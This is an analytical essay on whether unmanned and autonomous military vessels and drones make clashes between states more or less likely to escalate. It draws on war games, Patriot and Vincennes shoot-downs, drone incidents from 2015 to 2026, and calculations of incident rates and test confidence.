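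Jonathan Panter, a former US Navy officer, discusses this second effect in *Naval Escalation in an Unmanned Context*. He expects most unmanned ships to work in networks with each other and with crewed ships, so hacking one may affect the rest. Small scout vessels would also be tempting targets for a state that wanted to blind its opponent before attacking. A government that lost five scouts in one night would have good reason to fear that a war had begun, even though nobody had died.

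Panter also points out that some ships that look unmanned will have small crews aboard during a changeover that could last decades. A navy might sink one believing it had no crew. The other side would then have to decide whether to believe that the attacker did not know the dead sailors were aboard.

### A machine that can afford to wait

Roboticists who favour autonomous weapons count the freedom to hold fire among a machine's advantages. This freedom matters most when it is unclear whether a target is hostile. Suppose a fast craft with an estimated 20 percent chance of being hostile approaches a patrol boat that would not survive an attack. If the boat has five sailors aboard, the expected loss from waiting is one life (0.2 × 5), whereas if it is uncrewed, the expected loss is a fifth of the boat's price, which a navy could accept many times over.

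This reasoning fails if the boat is guarding a crewed ship, because waiting then puts people at risk. It also weakens as the machines become more valuable to their owner. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) warns of "use-them-or-lose-them" pressure around military AI systems that are powerful but vulnerable. A government that would accept losing a single drone might still strike early if it feared losing a thousand.

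Designers also have to choose to program restraint into the machine. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, imagine an autonomous system that patrols a tense border. It may protect soldiers, but it could mistake warning shots for an attack and return fire, or advise its operators to do so. Even though the machine feels no fear, its software can still treat gunfire as a reason to shoot. The argument so far therefore shows only that restraint is easier to program into a machine than to demand of a frightened crew.

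### Logs, and the absence of fear and anger

An autonomous system can record what its sensors detected, which orders it received and what it did, and this record is probably more reliable than a sailor's memory of a few frightening seconds. After an accidental attack, the system's owner could read the log, find that no officer had ordered the attack, and admit the mistake before the other side acted.

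A weapon's log may not convince the other side, because the owner could have edited it, and proving otherwise might mean showing a rival the weapon's secret software. The log may also be out of reach. Panter notes that a drone aircraft returns to base within hours, while an unmanned ship stays out much longer, so engineers examine the ship less often and have more trouble telling an ordinary fault from a cyberattack. Even a complete log might record that a neural network classified a ferry as a warship, but not why.

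There may also be fewer witnesses whose accounts can be checked against the log. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper with the same lead author, argues that war crimes become easier to hide when fewer people are on the battlefield. Logs help an honest investigation, but the force under investigation usually owns them.

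The claim that machines do not tire is the easiest to accept. Lewis (2018), in *AI and Autonomy in War*, a report for the American research organisation CNA, lists speed, accuracy and the ability to work around the clock among the advantages of AI over people. He thinks the most common fears about military AI involve little risk, partly because they ignore the larger process in which armed forces use weapons. But he measures risk by outcomes such as civilian casualties and friendly fire. A weapon that accurately sank a warship nobody should have attacked could start a war while doing well on both measures.

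Machines do not panic, but they also cannot object to orders. *The AI Risk Spectrum* counts an operator's ability to refuse unethical orders among the limits on traditional weapons. Machines also make mistakes that people would not. Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2025) give the example of a targeting model that learned to recognise vehicles in forests and misidentifies them in a desert. Software may well recognise a boat better than a sailor who has been on watch for 20 hours, but it is less likely to be better at recognising a warning or an attempt to surrender.

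### From remote pilots to software that chooses

Lin-Greenberg's evidence comes from remotely piloted aircraft. His argument about losses should apply fairly well to autonomous systems, since anger over a loss depends mostly on whether anyone was aboard and much less on whether a person or software was steering.

The argument is weaker when an autonomous weapon starts the incident itself. Lin-Greenberg's account is about states that lose a machine and can overlook the loss, but a state whose weapon attacked first has to explain the attack. Lin-Greenberg told MIT News that the effect of greater autonomy is still an open question.

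Autonomy could also prevent leaders from backing out of a confrontation between machines, since they can do so only if they can still recall the machines. Panter draws on the idea, from the study of crisis bargaining, that a state can make a threat believable by tying its own hands. A state could send vessels it cannot recall through a blockade, leaving the blockading navy to choose between shooting and giving way. If people steered the vessels remotely, the state could still turn them round. The blockading navy might be unable to tell which kind it faced, and the sender might lie about it.

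### When the machine kills someone

Suppose the patrol drone sinks the neighbour's naval boat and eight sailors drown. The drone's owner has lost nobody, but the neighbour decides whether to retaliate. Its emotional reason for hitting back, to avenge its dead, and its instrumental reason, to stop the weapon, both apply in full.

In *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg claims that drone attacks are also less likely to offend the honour of the state they hit. This is plausible for a strike on an empty radar station, where the attacker has risked little and killed nobody, but much harder to believe if the strike has killed eight people.

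The neighbour would also lack an equivalent target, because the drone has no crew to kill and shooting down another drone might seem too weak a response. The neighbour might instead attack the base that launched the drone, which would move the fighting from the sea to the owner's territory. Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2024) warn of a similar risk in wars between unequal powers, where a weak state that cannot inflict casualties on an army of machines may turn to terrorism, assassination or attacks on civilians. The case for restraint, though strong when someone destroys a machine, is therefore weak when a machine kills people.

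### Cheap losses may mean more confrontations

The main objection to this view is that leaders have less reason to hold back a drone if nobody dies when it goes down. They may start confrontations they would otherwise have avoided, send machines closer to a rival's defences, and shoot at the rival's machines more freely.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues object to this view in their 2024 paper, even while assuming that autonomous weapons meet basic standards of military ethics and cause no more civilian casualties than conventional war. They think this assumption is optimistic. When machines replace soldiers, they argue, fewer people die on the attacker's side and fighting does less political damage to its leaders. A strong state can then invade a weak one with less opposition at home. States of similar strength become more likely to start "low intensity" conflicts, any of which might widen.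 Even if each conflict kills fewer people, total deaths can rise if there are enough additional conflicts.

Better engineering would make this problem worse, because more capable machines can replace more soldiers. The problem also doesn't depend on autonomy. Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that it arises even under strict human control, as long as the weapons are critical to warfare and take people off the battlefield.

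The least certain part of the argument is that states will fight more wars if they risk fewer soldiers. The paper cites earlier scholarship, some of which suggests that military dominance can increase smaller conflicts and terrorism, but it does not measure how often states with many drones start fights. Leaders deciding whether to go to war also consider money, allies and the chance of losing.

But Lin-Greenberg accepts much of the objection. In an earlier summary of his war-game paper, he writes that drones increase how often states use force but help to limit escalation. He writes in *Game of Drones* (2019) that states may send drones into rivals' airspace more often, and mentions Chinese flights near islands that Japan also claims. He also concedes that leaders who expect no retaliation may be more willing to shoot drones down.

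Panter adds that cheap machines can change where incidents happen. A navy might send small sonar craft near a rival's missile submarines because the craft carry no sailors or weapons. The rival might fear for its nuclear deterrent, so an incident there would be much more dangerous than one over a fishing ground, even if the lost machine cost the same.

### Half the risk per incident, three times the incidents

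Suppose crewed patrols along a sea boundary lead to 10 incidents a year, each with a 4 percent chance of escalating, and that unmanned patrols would lower that chance to 2 percent. With *n* incidents a year and a chance *p* that each escalates, the expected number of escalations is *np*. If the incidents are independent, the chance of at least one escalation in a year is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Patrols | Incidents a year | Chance that each escalates | Expected escalations a year | Chance of at least one in a year |
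|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed | 10 | 4% | 0.4 | 34% |
| Unmanned, same number of incidents | 10 | 2% | 0.2 | 18% |
| Unmanned, twice as many | 20 | 2% | 0.4 | 33% |
| Unmanned, three times as many | 30 | 2% | 0.6 | 45% |

If an incident involving a machine is half as likely to escalate as one involving a crew, replacing crews with machines halves the expected number of escalations, provided the number of incidents stays the same. If the number of incidents doubles, the expected number of escalations is the same as with crews. If the number of incidents triples, the expected number of escalations is 50 percent higher than with crews (3 × ½ = 1.5).

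The total harm from escalation depends on how severe the escalations are as well as how many occur. If using machines tripled the number of incidents, halved the chance that each one escalated, and made the average escalation a third less severe, the total harm from escalation would stay about the same (3 × ½ × ⅔ = 1).

Incidents can also kill people without escalating. If each crewed incident kills two people on average and each unmanned incident kills nobody, using unmanned systems saves 20 lives a year. With three times as many incidents, there are 0.2 more escalations a year, which cancels the saving if an average escalation kills 100 people. The toll might be lower if an escalation ended after a brief exchange of fire, but it would be far higher in a war.

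The danger of each incident might depend on earlier ones. Governments could get used to losing drones, which would make later incidents safer, or a run of losses could make them less willing to tolerate another.

### Replies, and a remedy that brings soldiers back

Lin-Greenberg's main reply is that drones have made states readier to use force, but the resulting confrontations have not necessarily escalated, though he does not claim that this must continue. He also argues that drones can prevent a larger conflict by gathering intelligence. For example, a drone could end a false alarm by showing that a rival's fleet is still in harbour. He argues that states already use drones against major rivals in serious disputes, and that a rival can escalate whatever the sender intended. He therefore does not accept that drone incidents stay calm only because leaders send drones on unimportant missions.

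The two sides are also partly discussing different flights, since Lin-Greenberg's theory is about drones that replace crewed aircraft and the objection is about missions that would not have happened with a crew. Comparing the number of patrols, attacks on them and acts of retaliation along one boundary before and after a switch to unmanned patrols would help to settle how much each kind of flight matters.

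Simmons-Edler and colleagues want to ban sending autonomous weapons into combat without a meaningful human presence alongside them, so that states that go to war still risk their own soldiers' lives. They concede that a state might need fully autonomous forces for deterrence if an aggressor built some that nothing else could counter. The ban would make leaders more reluctant to start a fight, but it would also bring back the deaths that make a fight hard to stop. A compromise might allow machines alone on routine patrols, so that a government could ignore a loss, and require soldiers in any invasion force, so that the prospect of deaths would deter the government from invading.

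## Do incidents become more frequent as machines multiply?

Making each incident less dangerous doesn't help if the number of incidents rises fast enough. That number depends on how often a machine fails per hour of use, how many hours the whole fleet operates, and what share of the failures reach outsiders, meaning a foreign force or civilians. If a drone falls into empty sea near its own coast, its owner has lost a drone, but nobody else has a reason to respond. If it falls onto a neighbour's trawler, the neighbour does. The expected number of incidents that reach outsiders is the product of the three quantities:

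incidents a year = failures per hour × hours a year × share of failures that reach outsiders

A claim that a new drone is safer than the old one usually concerns only the failure rate.

### A safer drone in a larger fleet

A hypothetical navy has 20 patrol drones, each of which flies 500 hours a year and fails once every 1,000 hours. One failure in 20 reaches outsiders. Some years later, the navy has 2,000 drones, and its engineers have made them ten times as reliable.

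| Fleet | Hours a year | Failures per 1,000 hours | Failures a year | Share that reach outsiders | Incidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 drones | 10,000 | 1 | 10 | 5% | 0.5 |
| 2,000 safer drones | 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| 2,000 safer drones, sent closer to foreign ships | 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| 2,000 safer drones, kept in emptier waters | 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.5% | 0.5 |

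The new drones cause ten times as many incidents even though they are ten times safer per hour, because they fly 100 times as many hours. Engineers would have to cut the failure rate to one per 100,000 hours to hold the total at one incident every two years. The navy could get the same result by keeping its drones away from other people. This might work for supply drones that fly behind their own lines, but drones that watch a disputed boundary have to fly near foreign ships.

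If the rival buys more machines too, a larger share of failures will probably affect outsiders. With ten times as many foreign vessels in the same waters, a failing drone is about ten times as likely to have one nearby, at least while that chance is small. So if both fleets grow tenfold and the failure rate stays the same, the number of incidents between them grows about a hundredfold.

The net change in a navy's incidents is the number its machines cause minus the number that any crewed patrols they replace would have caused. Governments want to buy such large fleets that the total seems likely to rise even if the machines improve a good deal. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and nobody has published the data needed to check it.

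### What a clean test record can prove

Armed forces test their machines before using them, but they would need enormous tests to show that the rate of a rare failure is low enough.

Let *p* be the chance that a drone fails in one trial, and suppose that the trials are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on another. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that would make such a clean run only 5 percent likely:

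(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. After 300 trials without a failure, the navy can be 95 percent confident that the drone fails in at most about 1 percent of trials. The true rate could be far lower, or zero, but the trials can't show that.

By the same standard, the navy needs three million hours without a dangerous failure to show that such failures happen less than once in a million hours. A hundred drones flying day and night would take almost three and a half years to log those hours. If one failure occurred in that time, the upper bound on the failure rate would rise to about 4.7/*n*, and the test would have to be more than 50% longer.

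Most programmes would have to accept less testing. After 10,000 hours without a failure, the upper bound is three failures per 10,000 hours. The large fleet in the table flies a million hours a year, so this test record is compatible with as many as 300 failures a year, 15 of which would reach outsiders. A new version of the software resets *n* to zero, unless engineers can show that the change has no effect on the failures that concern them.

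Software can contain many errors that cause failures only rarely. Scharre cites estimates of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code as the industry average, and 0.1 to 0.5 after rigorous testing in some cases. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even the lower rates would leave between 2,000 and 10,000 errors, most of them probably harmless. NASA got the errors in the space shuttle's software down to zero, but that software had only about 500,000 lines, and teams of engineers went through them.

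Simulations can supply millions of trials at little expense, but only of situations that someone thought to simulate. On their first deployment to the Pacific, eight F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computer systems when they crossed the international date line. Everyone knew where the line was, but the tests had not revealed how crossing it would affect the software, and more flights on one side of it would not have revealed this either.

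Systems that learn from data have a similar weakness. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a weapon trained for many climates but field-tested only in temperate Europe. Engineers keep adjusting it until it does well there, which may make it worse in the tropics. It can then fail in places its training data covered, and the failures can be hard to detect.

### Copies that fail together

The F-22s also show why the trials may not be independent. All eight jets had the same software and met the same condition, so their failures revealed only one software fault.

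If 1,000 drones each have a one in 1,000 chance of failing on any given day, and they fail independently, about one fails each day. The chance that ten or more fail on the same day is roughly one in nine million. If instead all the failures come from a shared fault, triggered by a condition that arises on one day in 1,000, then all the drones fail on that day and none fail on the other 999. The average is still one failure a day, but a commander who could easily cope with losing one drone a day might not cope with losing all 1,000 at once, which would happen about every three years.

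A shared fault also makes a test record look much better than it is. The fleet has a 69 percent chance of getting through its first year without the condition arising. An engineer who treated such a year as 365,000 independent drone-days would put the failure rate below one in 120,000. But a shared fault has had only 365 trials, one for each day, so the bound is about one in 120.

Scharre points out that soldiers are less likely than machines to make identical mistakes, but armed forces train people to act alike, and crew members listen to each other. Armed forces could reduce the risk of identical mistakes across a fleet by running several kinds of software in it, though they would then have more programs to test and maintain.

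### An enemy who chooses the conditions

Past trials are a poor guide to how often a machine will fail against an enemy, who can look for the conditions in which it fails and create them on purpose. If a certain arrangement of reflectors makes a drone mistake a ferry for a warship, the drone might encounter it by chance once in 10,000 flights, and testers could easily miss it. Once an enemy knows about it, the drone may encounter it on every flight, and the failure rate in tests no longer helps predict the failure rate in use.

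Image recognition can fail in ways people would not expect. Scharre reports an experiment in which neural networks, programs that learn from examples, generally identified objects about as well as people did. But they also labelled pictures that looked like static or wavy lines as animals and other objects, with more than 99.6 percent confidence. An enemy who finds such patterns can try using them on the battlefield.

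Most enemies would use such tricks to protect their own forces, and a drone that attacks a decoy in an empty field does not harm third parties. The danger to them is greater when someone gains from an attack on the wrong ship, or when jamming sends a drone across a boundary. Fighting also exposes faults that engineers can fix, so a system that has survived years of jamming may be more reliable than one with a perfect record on a test range.

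### The USS Vincennes in 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf. All 290 people aboard died, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. People often cite the case in discussions of autonomous weapons because the ship had Aegis, a highly automated combat system that tracks many targets at once.

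Aegis worked properly on the day Iran Air Flight 655 was shot down. According to the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the system's sensor data were accurate, and its designers had never claimed that it could identify types of aircraft, a task they left to the crew.

A sailor checked the airliner's transponder, the device that answers radar queries with a code, and got a reply that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. He had aimed the query at the area around Bandar Abbas, the airfield the airliner had left. The query stayed aimed there as the airliner flew away, so the reply may have come from another aircraft. Later a crew member reported that the plane was descending towards the ship, although it was climbing. Three others supported the report, and it is unclear whether they had reached that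 view independently. The captain, who was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and had less than five minutes to decide, gave the order to fire.

People misidentified the aircraft and a person decided to attack it, so autonomy did not cause the shoot-down. The equipment's design probably contributed. The crew had to move the transponder query by hand, and the large display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. More automation at these two points might have helped.

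Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that either mistake changed the outcome, because the aircraft was heading straight for the ship and did not answer its warnings. But he was not a detached judge. He had said in his first public account that the airliner was diving, outside its normal corridor and flying at more than 500 miles an hour. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that the investigation contradicted him on all three points.

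### The Patriot cases of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. A Patriot battery fires missiles at incoming missiles and aircraft, and its software classifies what the radar detects.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. The software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and displayed it as coming straight at the battery. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, not just the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's descent met these criteria. Its friend-or-foe transponder did not reply, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show.

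The Patriot system misidentified the aircraft, and its crew, who had about a minute to decide, approved the shot. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The British board of inquiry also lists the battery's "autonomous" operation as a contributory factor. Here "autonomous" means that the battery had no direct link to its headquarters, because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. It does not refer to machine autonomy. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a shorter American account, attributes the misidentification to the failed transponder and adds that the crew followed existing procedures.

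The second case, on 2 April, comes closer to a failure of autonomy. After the loss of the Tornado, crews kept their batteries on standby so that they could not fire automatically. In Scharre's account, a battery detected a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator brought the battery to "ready" to prepare for it. But the battery was in auto-fire mode, which the operator had forgotten or never known, so it fired without approval. Its interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Nathan White.

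Other accounts differ on how the jet came to be hit. The news report *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* says that two batteries had mistaken the jet itself for an Iraqi missile, and that soldiers had broken launch procedures. Agreement between two batteries is less reassuring if they run the same software and scan the same sky. If each wrongly identifies a missile once in 1,000 flights, and their errors are independent, both do so once in a million flights. With the same software and the same sky, the chance that both are wrong could be close to one in 1,000. Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, writes that the military took more than 20 months to release its findings.

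If Scharre's version is right, autonomy and the crew's misunderstanding of the mode both caused the incident, and neither would have been enough alone. Autonomy was a cause because the machine fired without anyone approving that shot.

The causes of both cases date from well before the war. John Hawley, a researcher at the US Army Research Laboratory, studied the cases at the request of an Army general. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), he found that operational tests had already shown that the Patriot system misclassified aircraft. Developers had not fully fixed the problem, and the Army had not taught crews about it. Crews learned to react quickly and trust the system, which made automation bias more likely.

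The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, adds that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, however, the batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights. Even software that mistook only one flight in 10,000 for a missile would have given about four false warnings alongside nine real ones, so almost a third of its warnings would have been wrong. On a tense boundary where nobody has fired yet, every missile warning is false, however accurate the software is.

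A system that always waited for a careful human decision would have had its own drawbacks. The nine missiles threatened areas that the Patriots were defending, and none of them did any damage.

### Drone boats off California, and the wars of 2025 and 2026

The US Navy had two accidents with autonomous boats in the summer of 2025. Reuters reported that one boat stalled during a test off California in July. While officials tried to fix the software, another drone boat ran into its side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. A few weeks earlier, a drone boat suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the sea. Rescuers got him out, and he declined medical attention.

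In these cases the machines moved in ways nobody wanted, so autonomy looks like a more direct cause than it was on the Vincennes. However, an anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from a combination of human error and software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and external autonomous software. The Navy and the two manufacturers declined to comment. The accidents also happened in tests, where engineers expect things to go wrong and no foreign navy is close by. They are good evidence that this technology was immature in 2025, but little evidence of how often mature boats would collide with a neighbour's ships.

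No public investigation of an autonomous weapon in the wars of 2025 and 2026 seems to match the detail of the Patriot inquiries, although those wars should have produced far more evidence. An attack drone usually destroys itself and its records on impact, so investigators have little evidence to examine. In March 2026 US senators asked Pete Hegseth for answers about the bombing of a school during the war with Iran. American forces reportedly used software to help find targets in that war, but the senators' request does not establish that software had any part in the strike.

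### People make the same mistakes

People working without such automation have often attacked their own side, including in the same war as the Patriot cases. The day after the Tornado was lost, an American A-10 attack aircraft fired on a company of US Marines at Nasiriyah. The US Air Force's *Friendly fire investigation findings released* (2004) attributes the attack to poor communications and a battle plan that had changed during the fighting, and says the pilots acted appropriately on the information they had. The Defense Science Board mentions another case, in which the crew of a US aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile system and fired on it.

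Such mistakes also happen in training. In March 2001 a Navy pilot in Kuwait mistook an observation post for his target and dropped three 500-pound bombs on it. *Pilot Error Caused Bombing Deaths at Kuwaiti Range* (Rhem, 2001) reports six dead and 11 injured.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger, recalls a battle in Afghanistan in August 2009, when radio intercepts suggested that enemy fighters were closing in on his platoon. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they wounded two Rangers. As on the Vincennes, several people made the same mistake, which weakens the idea that human errors are always varied.

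Ramos thinks software that compared the reports and pointed out contradictions might have helped him, but he opposes letting a machine make the decision in close combat. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in less cluttered settings such as open ocean and structured airspace. The Vincennes and Patriot cases are reason for caution about that exception, because they happened in the sky, where it is fairly easy to detect an object but can be hard to tell whose it is. The risk seems to depend on how many friendly, neutral and civilian craft are nearby.

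None of these cases shows whether people or machines make fewer mistakes at the same task. A pilot bombing a range, a platoon under fire and a missile battery defending itself face different problems and have different numbers of chances to make an error. To compare people and machines fairly, an armed force would have to give both the same recorded radar tracks, including rare and misleading ones, and count the wrong decisions each made. It would also have to test people working with the machine, since most forces would use it that way.

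Combat alone will seldom provide enough cases to compare a machine's error rate with that of human crews. If human crews attacked the wrong target once in 10,000 engagements, it would take about 30,000 engagements without a mistake to show with 95 percent confidence that a machine was no worse. American Patriot units had 11 engagements in the whole 2003 invasion of Iraq.

### The missing denominators

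Even the Patriot cases, which are unusually well documented, give very different error rates depending on what the two shoot-downs are divided by.

| Divided by | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Engagements by US Patriot units | 11 | 1 in 5.5 (18%) |
| Days of operation, summed over 60 batteries | 1,800 | 1 in 900 |
| Coalition flights | 41,000 | 1 in 20,500 |
| Possible pairings of a flight with a battery | 2.46 million | 1 in 1.23 million |

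Hawley reports the first figure, which the Army considered unacceptable. It is very uncertain because it is based on only 11 engagements, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 52 percent. The Defense Science Board's reasoning was closer to the last row, since it said that batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. That row is only a rough guide, because most flights never came near most batteries.

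The forecast also depends on the choice of denominator. In a war of the same length with ten times as many batteries and ten times as many flights, there would be 20 shoot-downs if they rise in proportion to the batteries' total days of operation, but 200 if they rise in proportion to the number of battery-flight pairings. Two shoot-downs in one war are too few to show which estimate is closer.

Public databases of AI accidents don't solve this problem, because they count accidents but not hours of use. The summary of the drone-boat accidents in OECD's *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025), which the site labels as AI-generated, mentions software glitches but leaves out the human error that Reuters reported. The AI Incident Database's *Patriot Missile System Misclassified US Navy Aircraft* wrongly attributes the Patriot to the Navy. It also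 says that an operator fired the missiles, which conflicts with Scharre's account of the auto-fire mode. The number of entries could rise because accidents have become more common, fleets have grown, or journalists have taken more interest.

To find out whether incidents become more frequent, an armed force would need to record how many hours each type of system spends choosing its own actions, separately from hours under remote control. It would need to count failures and near misses, including every time a supervisor stopped the machine, and note the software version and whether the machine was being jammed. It would also need to record how often the system came within range of foreign forces or civilians, and keep the same records for crewed units doing the same job. The incident repository that some people have proposed in the United States would be much more useful if it collected these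 figures along with accident reports. Armed forces probably hold some of them already, but publishing them would help an enemy find the machines' weaknesses.

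## Do incidents that involve machines lead to escalation?

More incidents would be tolerable if governments almost never escalated in response. Since 2015 several governments have lost drones to a rival's forces or found a rival's drones in their airspace, and none of the incidents below started a war by itself. But people flew most of these drones by remote control, and others seem to have followed programmed routes. The incidents are therefore evidence of how governments react to losing a machine, but tell us very little about machines that choose their own targets.

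### Lost drones, and a crew that nearly died

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk, a surveillance drone worth $130 million, near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran said the drone had entered its airspace, which the United States denied. Relations were already bad because Donald Trump had pulled out of the nuclear deal with Iran. Trump said afterwards that nobody had been in the drone, and that a crew would have made "a big, big difference". According to Lin-Greenberg, the United States responded with a cyberattack.

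The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) attributes the restraint to the fact that Iran had destroyed a drone. This is probably part of the explanation, but the United States still came close to bombing Iran. Trump said he called off strikes on three sites ten minutes beforehand, after a general told him that about 150 people would die. He thought this was out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned drone. His reasoning depended on the expected Iranian deaths as well as on the drone having no crew, so he might have let the strike go ahead if the planned target had been an unstaffed radar.

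The same president reacted very differently six months later, when a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor. The United States blamed a militia backed by Iran and bombed it, then killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases that housed American troops. The contractor's death doesn't fully explain the US response, because a crowd also attacked the US embassy in Baghdad before the United States killed Soleimani.

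Two incidents over the Black Sea allow a rougher comparison. On 29 September 2022, a Russian Su-27 fighter released a missile near a British RC-135, a surveillance plane that can carry about 30 people. Russia blamed a technical malfunction. Ben Wallace, Britain's defence secretary, told Parliament he accepted this explanation, and the patrols resumed with fighter escorts. A year later, the BBC cited Western defence sources who said the pilot had taken an ambiguous instruction as permission to fire and that his first missile had missed.

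On 14 March 2023, two Russian Su-27s dumped fuel on an American MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Black Sea, and one struck its propeller, forcing the drone's operators to bring it down in the water. Russia denied any contact between the aircraft. The United States summoned the Russian ambassador, released video from the drone and kept flying in the region.

Neither Britain nor the United States retaliated with force. The RC-135 case shows that a government can also choose not to pursue an incident that endangered a crew, if it is willing to accept that a malfunction caused it. The case doesn't show what Britain would have done if the missile had hit the aircraft.

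Lin-Greenberg opens his paper with two cases that are easier to compare. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria but did not attack Turkey itself. After North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969 and killed 31 people, the United States mobilised a large force but launched no strikes. Governments often stop short of war even after losing a crew, so using a drone may mostly reduce the size of the response.

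### Drones in NATO airspace, and over the Arabian Sea

In September 2025 about 20 Russian drones entered Poland overnight, and NATO aircraft shot some of them down. Russia denied aiming them at Poland. Poland asked its allies for formal consultations, and NATO sent more forces to its eastern flank. Later that month three Russian fighter jets flew into Estonian airspace. NATO aircraft intercepted them but did not try to shoot them down, and Estonia expelled a Russian diplomat, as MIT News recounts.

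NATO countries seem more willing to fire at a drone than at a crewed jet. This fits Lin-Greenberg's view that drones make the use of force more common and each use less dangerous. But if armed forces get used to firing quickly at anything that looks unmanned, they could fire at aircraft or boats with people aboard.

In February 2026 an American F-35 shot down an Iranian drone approaching the aircraft carrier Abraham Lincoln in the Arabian Sea. Talks between the two governments went ahead the same week, but within about a month the countries were at war. There is no good reason to think the lost drone caused the war, but the case shows that a calm reaction to a lost drone is weak evidence that a crisis is under control.

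### Why the record may mislead

Critics of Lin-Greenberg's view point out that governments choose where to send drones, but the side that shoots also makes a choice. An Iranian commander said that in 2019 a crewed American patrol plane was flying near the Global Hawk and that Iran decided not to fire at it. If this is true, Iran picked the drone because it wanted to avoid a war. No one makes that choice when a weapon malfunctions, so the victims could react worse than the 2019 case suggests.

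It is also unclear which incidents are missing from the record. A government can keep quiet about a lost drone, so the public cases probably leave out many that ended calmly, which would make drone incidents look more likely to escalate than they are. Historians may also treat a drone loss shortly before a war as a detail of that war rather than as an incident that escalated, which would make escalation look less likely than it is.

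A good record may also depend on conditions that autonomous systems would remove. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* makes this argument about the Cold War, when no smaller conflict grew into a war between great powers. It says governments managed a continuously high risk, sometimes only just, with hours to decide and a shared understanding of each other's nuclear red lines. Similarly, Trump had most of a day to consider how to respond to the Global Hawk shootdown. No one would have that much time if two drone fleets were reacting to each other within seconds.

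There are also far too few cases to tell whether incidents with machines escalate less often than incidents with crews. Five of the incidents above involved drones (Turkey in 2015, Iran in 2019, the Black Sea in 2023, Poland in 2025 and the Arabian Sea in 2026), and none escalated. Even if they were a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true escalation rate of up to 45 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If 4 percent of incidents with crews escalated and 2 percent of incidents with machines did, a researcher would need roughly 1,100 incidents of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

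### Seven war games about one lost aircraft

An experiment avoids these selection problems because the researcher randomly assigns which participants lose a drone and which lose a crewed aircraft. Lin-Greenberg divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams. Each team acted as an American planning staff and had 30 minutes to recommend a response to a senior commander. In the scenario, the fictional state of Katunia shoots down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring ally, and the wreckage falls in Katunia. The aircraft was a Predator drone for four teams and an MC-12 for the other three, who were told that all four crew members had died.

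None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended a military strike, whereas all three that lost a crew did. If three of the seven teams would have chosen to strike whatever they had lost, there is a 1 in 35 chance that random assignment would put exactly those three in the crewed group. Lin-Greenberg does not rely on statistics of this kind because seven games are too few. He puts more weight on what the players said. An Army colonel on a team that had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off," while players who had lost a drone joked about sending Katunia a bill.

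The teams that lost a drone still worried about looking weak, more than Lin-Greenberg had expected. One planned a show of force near the disputed region. Another threatened to use force after any further attack and wanted fighter jets to escort its drones. In a world with many drones, the threat would make a second loss harder to ignore, and the escorts would put pilots in range of the missiles that threaten the drones.

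The games can't show whether the crew's deaths or the mere presence of a crew made the difference. In a survey by Lin-Greenberg, 158 American officers read a similar story and chose from five responses, ranging from doing nothing to a limited airstrike on the missile site. The pilot died in some versions and was captured or rescued in others. The officers preferred a stronger response to the loss of a crewed aircraft than to the loss of a drone, even when the pilot survived.

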